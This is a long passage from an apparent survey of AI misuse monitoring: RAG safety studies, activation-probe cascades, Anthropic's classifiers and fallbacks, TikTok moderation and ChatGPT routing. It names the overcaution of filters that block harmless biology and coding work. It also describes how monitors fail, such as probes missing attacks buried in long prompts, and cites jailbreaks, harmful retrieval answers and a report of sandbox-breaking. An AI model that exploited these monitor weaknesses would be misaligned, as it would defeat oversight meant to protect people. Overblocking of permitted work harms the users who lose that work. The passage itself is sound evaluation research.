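In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) avoid some of these complications with a simpler setup. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first alone and then with five Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by BM25, and an automated judge decided whether each response was unsafe. Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, mostly less safely. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

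Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of that rise. Two automated judges found no harmful answer in 94.7% of the retrieved sets. The table separates the results by document safety.

| Model | Unsafe responses without documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
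| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama-3-8B was about four times as likely to give a harmful response when it received an unsafe set of documents, but such sets were rare. If a perfect document filter had replaced them all with safe ones, the model's overall rate of harmful responses would have fallen only from 9.2% to about 7.9%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe responses to safe documents and found two patterns. Sometimes a model turned harmless information to a harmful purpose, such as using an article about police GPS trackers to advise someone on avoiding pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over well to a task that looks like summarising sources.

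The effect isn't inevitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed very little with safe documents, even though it was the most accurate of the eleven models at answering harmless questions from retrieved text. Gemma-7B also looks safe in the table, but some of its apparent safety came from reading the documents poorly, since it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in them.

### The selection or the mere presence of text

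These results don't show whether the harm comes from which documents the retriever selects or from having any documents at all. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran the best test so far in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They removed the retriever, chose the documents themselves, and asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with random harmless articles, with articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer, and with a Wikipedia article that did. The table lists the share of responses that contained the specific harmful information.

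| Model | No documents | Random articles | Same topic, no answer | Article with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

For every model, harmful answers were far more common when the selected article contained the answer than when the added text was only on the same topic. Random articles made harmful answers rarer. Three automated safety judges, deciding by majority, also found the most harmful responses with the article containing the answer and the fewest with random articles. Articles on the same topic kept the rate of harmful responses at about its original level or below it for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, and raised it slightly for Phi.

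Qwen was the exception. The judges flagged clearly more of its responses when it had articles on the same topic than when it had no documents. In one case, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given random articles, it said only that the information was missing. Given related articles, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then supplied one from its own knowledge. This is the second pattern that An and colleagues described, and it depended on the topic of the articles.

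The two studies disagree about how common that pattern is, perhaps partly because they define a safe document differently. An and colleagues called a document unsafe only if both of their judges agreed, so some of their "safe" sets may have contained useful fragments of an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded any question whose related articles answered it even partially. They also used different questions and mostly newer models. Their stricter test is better evidence that most of the harm comes from selection, although Qwen's results show that related text can be enough to cause harm in some models.

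The low figures for random articles are weaker evidence of safety than they appear because the prompts differed. Without documents, the prompt told models to answer from their own knowledge, but with documents, it told them to use only what they had been given. A model given three articles about gardening and birds can decline simply because they don't contain the answer. When asked a question about causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 called the request inappropriate and unsafe without documents, but with random ones it said only that they lacked the information. A refusal based on missing information offers no protection once the retriever finds a page that contains it. To isolate the effect of added text, researchers would need to supply random articles and also let the model use its own knowledge, which neither study did with harmful questions.

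A weak retriever can therefore make a strong model look safer than it is. If a developer tests harmful questions with a search tool that misses the pages with the answers, the model will refuse many of them for lack of information. A better tool could then raise the rate of harmful answers without any change to the model. Yu and colleagues saw no such rise when they improved their search queries, but they measured recall on unrelated factual claims, so the better queries may not have found any more harmful answers.

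Testing a model without documents gives some indication of how it will behave with them. Phi-4 was the safest of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's five models both with and without retrieval, and Llama came second. But Qwen ranked third without documents and last when given the article that answered the question, so the ranking without documents isn't reliable enough to make testing with retrieval unnecessary. None of the five models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the researchers left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. Their results therefore don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 resist retrieved text as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

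## Tests of monitoring systems with a cheap first stage

A misuse monitor looks for conversations in which someone tries to get harmful help from an AI model, such as instructions for a cyberattack. In a typical cascade, an activation probe computes a score from the model's internal states while the model reads the prompt or writes its answer. If the score crosses a threshold, a language model reads and scores the conversation, and the service blocks the answer or lets it through. Otherwise, the conversation continues without review. Some systems also let the probe block extreme cases alone, and others average its score with the language model's. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigating agent.

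### Gemini's probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues used the two-threshold rule to monitor prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyber misuse. They combined the false alarm and miss rates on nine test sets into one weighted error, which was 2.6% for their chosen probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it reviewed every prompt. The cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, but the error bars were so wide that the result suggests only that a cascade can roughly match a language model that reads every prompt.

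A cascade with Flash also beat Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Reviewing 8% of equally long prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as reviewing them all, so the larger saving probably comes from escalating fewer or shorter prompts.

Because the weights favour monitors that rarely disturb ordinary users, a monitor can have a low error and still miss many attacks. On a set of attacks that a language model generated to be hard to detect, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The cascade's recall on such attacks depends on how many score above the probe's lower threshold.

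The largest failures came with long prompts, many of them close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Chosen probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
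| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A short harmful request barely changes an average over nearly a million tokens. The chosen probe avoids this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest result. Both probes read the same model's states and trained only on short texts, so the states must have contained the evidence that the averaging probe missed. The averaging probe missed only 14% of short attacks, so a developer who tested it on short prompts would have had no warning of its failure on long ones.

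Taking the highest value means that one misleading passage can set off a false alarm. The linear probe with the moving average found nearly all the long attacks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training on long prompts also worked well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### Adding a first stage at Anthropic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested monitors against people paid to get past them. The monitors protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

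| Monitor | Traffic reaching the larger classifier | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | No cascade | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 100% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
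| Probe, then a classifier | About 5.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The second and third rows compare a monitor without a first stage to one with it. The vulnerability rate was almost the same, even though the larger classifier processed only a tenth of the traffic in the second of these tests. But with two discoveries in one test and five in the other, either true rate could be several times the other. The researchers also upgraded the larger classifier and changed the questions and payments between the tests, so the first stage wasn't the only difference. Experts working outside the paid programme found attacks on the third system that worked on most questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

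The small classifier still used a fair amount of computing, about a third as much per exchange as the larger one. For every 100 exchanges, it used as much as 33 calls to the larger classifier, which ran only about ten times. The small classifier therefore accounted for about 77% of the total computing. Replacing it with a probe on the model's own states removed almost all of that 77%, and the final system used about one-fortieth as much computing as the single classifier that read everything.

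When the probe in the final system escalates an exchange to the classifier, the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses if the total is too high. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. It escalated 5.5% of exchanges and refused 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

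The researchers set the small classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in the company's own records, so its high recall on those attacks doesn't predict its recall on new kinds of attack. The paid tests are better evidence because participants could try attacks that the developers hadn't seen, and any attack that got past the whole system counted. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final version. But a vulnerability rate measures how often determined people succeed, so a developer can't use it to calculate the share of harmful traffic that the probe clears.

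### Why a probe is a better-informed filter

A small separate model has to interpret a conversation from the text alone. If it can't process a technical argument or a long piece of code, it can't tell whether the text is dangerous. A probe uses the internal states of the larger model, which has already processed the conversation to answer it. The probe only has to recognise which patterns in those states go with harm, so it benefits from most of the larger model's understanding.

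Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model uses about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model uses about 8 billion operations per token. In earlier work, Anthropic found that simple linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from attack tests, Cunningham and colleagues' probe did better than the small classifier it later replaced and nearly as well as the larger classifier. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which matters less for a filter that only escalates exchanges to the next stage.

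On the long prompts in the Gemini study, Flash Lite, a smaller language model reading the text, missed 55% of the attacks, while the chosen probe on Flash's internal states missed 3%. The averaging probe used the same states and missed 99%, so access to the larger model's states helps only if the probe can extract the relevant information.

Probes also seem to make different mistakes from models that read text. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two text classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for the test. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found strongly correlated errors among probes, but it compared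 probes on different models. A probe and a text classifier may still complement each other when both judge the same conversation. That would improve a cascade's precision, but the probe would also clear more attacks that the classifier would have caught.

A probe also depends on the model it reads. If that model misinterprets a conversation, its internal states will probably reflect the error. A developer who replaces the model has to train and test a new probe, even if the policy on harmful requests stays the same.

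### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, including ordinary ones such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections. When given one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation at random, a probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave the high-stakes one the higher score more than 91% of the time on average.

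That is good ranking, but not good enough for a probe to work alone. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model found 55%. With false alarms on 20–40% of low-stakes conversations, the probe found substantially more, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend it as a first filter. At those rates, the reviewing model would have to read several times as much traffic as in Cunningham and colleagues' systems.

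In their cascade, a language model reviewed the conversations on which the probe was least certain, and the system averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter reviewer gave the same overall ranking quality as sending all of them. Even a 1-billion-parameter reviewer that was worse than the probe improved the combined result. With the most capable reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, the cascade came close to the reviewer's own accuracy using a fraction of the compute, but did not exceed it.

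The researchers' method of choosing uncertain conversations would need to change in a real service. They sent the reviewer the conversations whose scores were closest to the median. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. If only one conversation in ten thousand were harmful, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the reviewer would receive mostly those.

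The tests also left out many difficult cases. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers removed those it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Those conversations would probably benefit most from a second check. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the training data improved the probes' results, which suggests that some of their mistakes came from unfamiliar kinds of text and would be fairly easy to correct.

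### Finding harmful sessions and harmful steps

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe designed to work without a second stage. The probe reads the activations of Beam, a large language model, and keeps a running summary of the session. The researchers trained it on over a million labelled passages from agents' sessions, with one request, action or explanation per passage. They compared it with general-purpose language models that read the text, including Kimi K3, and set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

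The probe found 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 found 72.7%. For whole sessions, the rates were nearly equal, at 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi. A harmful session counts as caught if the monitor flags any passage in it, even one after the harm has begun. In 28% of harmful sessions, the probe's first alert came after the first harmful passage. A late alert may be good enough if the filter only has to choose sessions for later review, but the passage-level result is more relevant if the filter has to stop an agent before it acts.

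When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless validation sessions, the probe found 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi found 64.9%. But the text monitors did better on isolated requests at low false alarm rates.

Part of the probe's lead over the text monitors may come from how the researchers labelled the data. A language model labelled both the training and test passages by working through a long series of policy questions. The probe learned from those labels, while the text monitors received a policy prompt and judged each passage in one call. The probe may therefore have learned the labelling model's own judgments as well as how to recognise misuse.

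Tests on synthetic sessions also overstated the probe's recall. At the 1% setting, the probe found 92.1% of harmful synthetic sessions but only 72.7% of those from deployment data. At the looser 5% setting, it found 97.8% and 92.5%. A cascade with this setting in its first stage would therefore have a recall of at most 92.5% on deployment data like this.

Alfano and colleagues then applied the probe to recorded attacks on Beam. The share of attacks that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still succeeded undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would work against people trying to defeat it. Cunningham and colleagues' paid tests are stronger evidence on that point, though they concerned a different system and a different kind of harm.

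### When halving the traffic loses a third of the targets

A cheap first stage worked badly for Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *WebOverlay*. They wanted to find web pages where something covers the content, such as a cookie notice or a login box. To save money, they put an older object detector in front of the strong model that examined screenshots. Of the 2,364 test pages, 420 had an overlay. Each row of the table shows a different detector threshold.

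| Pages passed to the strong model | Overlays passed on (filter recall) |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

The filter had to drop about a third of the overlays to halve the strong model's work. It kept 69.0% of them, whereas keeping the same share of pages (46.7%) at random would have kept about 46.7%, so the filter was only moderately better than chance. The strong model found 86.9% of overlays when it examined every page. With the filter in place, it would find between 56% and 69%, depending on how many of the dropped overlays it would have missed anyway.

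The filter differs from the successful monitors mainly in how well it ranks items. Given one page with an overlay and one without, it scored the page with the overlay higher about 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong model and over 91% for McKenzie and colleagues' probes on their own task. A second candidate filter reached only 63%, and its scores were so close together that no threshold was useful.

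The detector ranked pages poorly partly because it received less information than the strong model. It had to fit an entire page into a square of 640 by 640 pixels. On a page 1,920 pixels wide and eight times as tall, this would shrink a 30-pixel close button to about one pixel in height. The strong model received full-width pictures of the top, middle and bottom of the page, where overlays normally appear. A probe, by contrast, works from states that the larger model computed after reading the full text.

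Overlays were also common, appearing on 17.8% of the pages. Even a perfect filter would have had to escalate that many, so a filter with the 5.5% escalation rate of Cunningham and colleagues' final system would miss most of them. When targets are rarer, a filter can spare the second stage more work, provided that it can recognise them.

Shrinking the page also hurt the performance of a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each page's longer side reduced to 1,280 pixels, Gemini found 13 of the 22 overlays on pages at least eight times as tall as they were wide. It found 21 when the researchers gave it the same three pictures as their own model. The resizing acted as an upstream filter, removing details that Gemini could otherwise have used. The problem was not visible on the shortest pages, where Gemini's recall was 99.4%.

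The study's labels were also skewed toward Gemini's verdicts, because annotators saw each verdict before giving their own and tended to agree with it. On a sample of long pages, Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.9% with these labels and 63.6% when annotators worked without seeing its verdicts. The count of 420 therefore probably omits some overlays that Gemini missed, and the filter's true recall could be higher or lower than the figure in the table.

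Huang and colleagues recommend running the strong model on every page when missed overlays matter, and using the cascade only to limit costs during peak loads.

### When the data change

A filter that ranks inputs well in testing can rank them poorly when the inputs change. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied this with two small image classifiers. The smaller one answered when its confidence was at least 70% and otherwise passed the image to the larger one. On clean images from ten categories, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, close to the larger model's 94.1%. When the researchers degraded the images without changing the threshold, the cascade failed in three ways.

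With mild noise, the larger model still classified 84% of the images correctly, but the smaller model's confidence became a much less reliable sign of which images needed the larger model. Mitra and colleagues calculated that better routing could have raised the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points. With severe noise on a harder task with 100 categories, both models were right only about 10% of the time, so better routing would hardly have helped.

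The third failure would be easy to mistake for good performance. When the images changed gradually over 30 frames, the cascade's answers varied less from frame to frame, but its accuracy on the ten-category task fell to 80–85%. The smaller model passed on between 34% and 39% of the images, down from 50.5%, and answered the rest by itself. If a misuse monitor's escalation rate fell in the same way, the rate alone wouldn't show whether attacks had become rarer or the filter had stopped recognising them.

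These were small image models, so the figures don't apply to language-model monitors. But the averaging probe in the Gemini study failed in much the same way as the first of these cascades. Its accuracy collapsed on long prompts, while Flash still found 94% of the attacks in the same prompts. A cascade built on that probe would have lost most of Flash's advantage unless its lower threshold sent nearly all long prompts on to Flash.

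### Filtering the prompt or the answer

When a filter blocks a prompt before the model answers, the model's own safety training has no effect on that prompt. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, measured the downside of this by putting the same filter before the model, after it, or in both places. They judged each arrangement by what users finally saw, and counted an answer as useful if it was harmless and relevant.

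The first test used 1,250 human-labeled conversations, many of them deliberately harmful. The second used 5,654 prompts from a public collection, with language models as judges.

| What the filter checks | Useful answers, first test | Harmful answers shown, first test | Useful answers, public prompts | Harmful answers shown, public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 47.8% | 1.28% | 84.3% | 0.28% |
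| Answer | 85.7% | 2.40% | 92.6% | 0.62% |
| Both | 45.8% | 0.96% | 83.2% | 0.19% |

Without any filter, the models in the first test gave useful answers 94.0% of the time and harmful ones 3.68% of the time, and they handled most of the harmful prompts safely. Filtering prompts prevented 30 harmful answers but removed about 580 useful ones, or 19 for each harmful answer prevented. Filtering answers prevented 16 harmful ones and removed about 100 useful ones, or six to seven for each. Filtering answers was easier because the filter didn't have to predict whether a suspicious prompt would lead to a harmful reply.

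Part of this gap comes from how a useful answer was defined. A model's refusal counted as useful if it addressed the request and explained the refusal, but the filter's standard blocking message did not count. An operator who considers the two equally good would benefit less from filtering answers. The gap was also much smaller on the public prompts, most of which were harmless. Some of those prompts were in the filter's training data, but leaving out that part of the collection did not change the order of the three arrangements.

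Filtering both prompts and answers let the fewest harmful answers through in both tests, but in the first test it also gave the fewest useful answers. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer first decide how many harmful answers are acceptable and then choose the most useful arrangement that stays below that limit. In the first test, only filtering both would meet a limit of 1%.

As an alternative to blocking flagged answers, the researchers had a small language model rewrite them, then ran the filter again on the new versions. In the first test, this raised the share of useful answers from 85.7% to 95.0%. The number of harmful answers stayed at 30 because the filter had never flagged them, so the rewriting model never received them. Some rewritten answers on sensitive subjects left out information about where to get help in a crisis.

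A monitor can also read the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues' single classifier did this and had about half the vulnerability rate of the separate prompt and answer classifiers, although the small number of vulnerabilities found makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, which shortens the delay for the user. Agents that can delete files or send messages while they work also need earlier checks, because a filter that reads only the final answer may detect harm after it has happened.

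## Reports from deployed platforms and assistants

A company that runs a filter on live traffic can easily count what the filter passes on, but has to do extra work to find out what the filter dropped. Companies therefore tend to publish more about a filter's savings and the strong model's results than about what the filter missed.

### TikTok's video moderation

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses to find videos that break its rules. The strong model combines an image encoder with a seven-billion-parameter language model. Large video platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, so running such a model on all of them would be too expensive.

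The filter is an embedding search. TikTok keeps a bank of "seed" videos, which are typical examples of high-risk content. Clustering software chooses some and human annotators choose others. The filter compares each new video's embedding with those of the seeds and passes the video on if it is similar enough. Only 2.5% of traffic reaches the strong model, which answers yes or no to a question about whether the video breaks a rule. The system uses the probability of "yes" as a score. If moderators notice a new kind of violation, they can add an example to the bank without labelling a new training set for the filter.

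TikTok tested the cascade on live traffic for 12 kinds of violation. Automated moderation actions rose by 41% on average, and by between 22% and 66% for individual kinds. Precision improved by 19%. If that is a relative increase over the same baseline, correct actions rose by about 68% (1.41 × 1.19). The filter may well have dropped many violations, but the cascade was clearly better than the realistic alternative, which was to do without the strong model. Wang and colleagues report that the cascade used 1.5% of the computation needed to run the strong model on everything. This is less than the 2.5% of traffic that the strong model handles, so the two figures presumably come from different measurements.

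The cascade's accuracy is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues tested the strong model on 50,000 videos drawn at random from the filter's output. Its best F1 score was 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional video classifier. Both scores exclude violations that the filter dropped, so using them to judge the whole system would introduce verification bias. The researchers describe the filter's recall as high but give no figure, and they acknowledge that its limitations leave a risk of missed violations.

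The published scores put a rough upper limit on the filter's recall. A model's best F1 score is its highest at any threshold, including one low enough to flag every video. Flagging every video gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of videos that break the rules. The weakest model in the comparison had a best F1 score of 31.3%, so that share can't have been higher than about 19%, or flagging every video would have scored better. If the test videos were typical of the filter's output, the violations it passed on made up less than 0.5% of all traffic (19% of 2.5%). The filter's highest possible recall then depends on how common violations are in all traffic.

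| Share of all videos that break the rules | Highest possible filter recall |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 23% |

Wang and colleagues don't report the overall share, so the filter could be very good or quite poor.

The violations the filter misses may also be the ones that most need the strong model. Wang and colleagues wanted a language model because conventional classifiers often overlook implicit violations, such as subtle misinformation. But a calm talk that makes a new false claim about a medicine may not resemble any seed video, in which case the filter never passes it to the language model.

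The filter also shaped the strong model's training, because the researchers matched the moderation examples to the filter's output. If TikTok switched to a filter that let through more varied videos, the strong model would have to judge kinds of video that were rare in its training data. Its score on the 50,000 test videos would then be a poor guide to its performance.

### How Claude Code reads a web page

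The main model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually doesn't receive the text of the web pages it consults, whereas the strong model in TikTok's cascade receives the videos that the filter passes on. According to Anthropic's documentation, a search returns only titles and addresses. To read a page, the main model writes a question about it, and a separate model call reads the page and returns an answer, which for most pages is all the main model receives.

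In recent versions of Claude Code, a web-fetch subagent reads web pages for users who sign in with a Claude account. By default, it runs on a model from Haiku, Anthropic's line of small models. Without the subagent, the page goes to whichever model Claude Code uses for background tasks.

According to the documentation, the result can omit anything Claude didn't ask about. Suppose a user wants to upgrade a database program. Claude finds the upgrade guide and asks the smaller model which command installs the new version. The smaller model replies with the right command. The guide also has a warning that the new version deletes old backups when it first starts, but the reply leaves this out because Claude asked only about the command. Claude runs the command and the user loses the backups. Testing either model separately would probably not reveal the problem, since the smaller model answered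 the question correctly and Claude might have stopped if it had read the warning.

An ordinary retriever is less restrictive in this respect because it passes on the text of the pages it picks, so the model can come across a warning it wasn't looking for. Claude Code's main model has to anticipate what might be important without seeing the page. It could send a broader question, such as what a user should know before upgrading, but the smaller model would then decide what to mention. It could also send a second question, but only if the first answer seemed incomplete.

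Claude Code handles long files on the user's computer differently. By default, one read returns at most 25,000 tokens. If a file is somewhat longer, Claude receives the first part with a notice stating how much it received and how to read the rest. If a file is above a certain size, Claude receives an error with instructions to read a portion. In cases where Claude must read a file before editing it, a partial read doesn't count. The main model can therefore detect that text is missing and retrieve it. An equally useful notice would be harder to write for a web page, because the smaller model would have to identify which omitted passages mattered for a task it has little information about.

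Users can press a key to see Claude's question and the answer it received, but they would have to open the page to find out what the answer left out. They can also assign a stronger model to the subagent, which should make the answers more accurate but doesn't fix a question that was too narrow. If the user's settings allow it, Claude can avoid the problem by downloading the page with a command-line tool and reading the text directly.

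The arrangement also has advantages. A short answer takes up much less of the main model's context window than a long page, and in the hospital-records experiments models often did better with less text. For a simple factual question, such as the name of a setting, the main model probably loses nothing. The risk is greatest when a page contains conditions or warnings that would change what the agent does next.

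### Sending risky requests to a less capable model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus line answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

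Anthropic deliberately made the first version of the filter too broad. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June launch announcement, acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and says they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They blocked almost everything in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company's tests suggested that Fable could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful work can look much like legitimate research. For example, scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Training a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

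In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Its researchers rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology mostly went to Fable, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

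*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Biology blocks fell by about 40% and cybersecurity blocks by about 60%. If the earlier biology reduction and this one apply to similar traffic, requests that caused 100 biology fallbacks at launch would now cause about nine (100 × 0.15 × 0.60). Flagged biology requests still go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8.

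A fall in these figures, as in any escalation rate, doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate or began to miss more. The figures can also fall because the developer decides to allow more requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of a 60% fall in false positives to a new policy that lets Fable search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits.

There is less evidence about harmful requests that classifiers miss. Anthropic verified that the August biology classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses, but didn't publish a miss rate with the update. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 had returned with an added classifier after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. The classifier blocked that technique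 in more than 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't carry over to new techniques.

Broader testing of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, including work by two outside organisations, found no jailbreak of critical severity. Like the paid attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers, these tests don't measure the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch.

Anthropic has published more about what ordinary users lose because of the filter. Its *System Card* (2026), a report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, includes scores for the same model with and without Fable's safeguards. In the two SWE-bench tests, a model has to fix problems in real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench it has to carry out tasks on a command line.

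| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallbacks | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On the SWE-bench tests, the filter made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, it interrupted 20.9% of the attempts, and Opus 4.8 completed them. Mythos 5, the underlying model, beat Opus 4.8 by 5.3 points, but Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was only 1.6 points. A customer whose work resembles Terminal-Bench would therefore get less than a third of the improvement that the underlying model's score suggests. The interruption rate was more than four times the average across ordinary sessions, so the average is a poor guide to how often the filter affects people who do this kind of work.

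The newer Fable 5.1 follows the same pattern, scoring 55.8% on a later version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1.

As with any router, tests of Fable's alignment don't cover the requests that another model answers. This probably matters little for Fable 5, because Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 as roughly comparable in alignment. It would matter more if the fallback were an older model with weaker safety training. To make a claim about the whole service, a developer has to test both models.

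### Sending sensitive messages to a more careful model

OpenAI built a router that works in the opposite direction, sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company announced the plan in early September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and was testing the system by the end of the month. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router decides separately for each message, and the switch is temporary.

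The router's scope and the model it sent messages to both changed during the autumn. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented it as a safeguard for moments of acute distress, while Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional subject. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a subject had to be. OpenAI (2025) later said that sensitive messages would go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. The company wanted people in distress to get a helpful reply more quickly.

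| | Claude Fable | ChatGPT's safety router |
|---|---|---|
| Where flagged messages go | A less capable model | A model meant to be more careful |
| Result of a miss | The most capable model receives a request it was not supposed to get | The user's usual model answers someone who may be in distress |
| Result of a false alarm | A harmless question gets a weaker answer | The user gets a model they did not choose |
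| What the user learns | The app gives notice of each switch | ChatGPT names the active model if asked |

A miss doesn't necessarily lead to harm in either system, because the model that receives the message has safety training of its own. For ChatGPT, the share of sensitive messages that get a good response is:

share handled well = filter recall × the careful model's success rate + (1 − filter recall) × the usual model's success rate

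Suppose that 1,000 messages show serious distress and the router catches 900, which it sends to the careful model. If the careful model responds well 98% of the time and the usual model 90% of the time, 28 messages get a poor response, 18 from the careful model and 10 from the usual one. Without the router, 100 would. If the router caught only 500, 60 would. An imperfect router can therefore greatly reduce the number of poor responses, but the 98% measured on the careful model would overstate how well the service handles distress. The service as a whole would respond well 97.2% of the time with the better router and 94% with the worse one.

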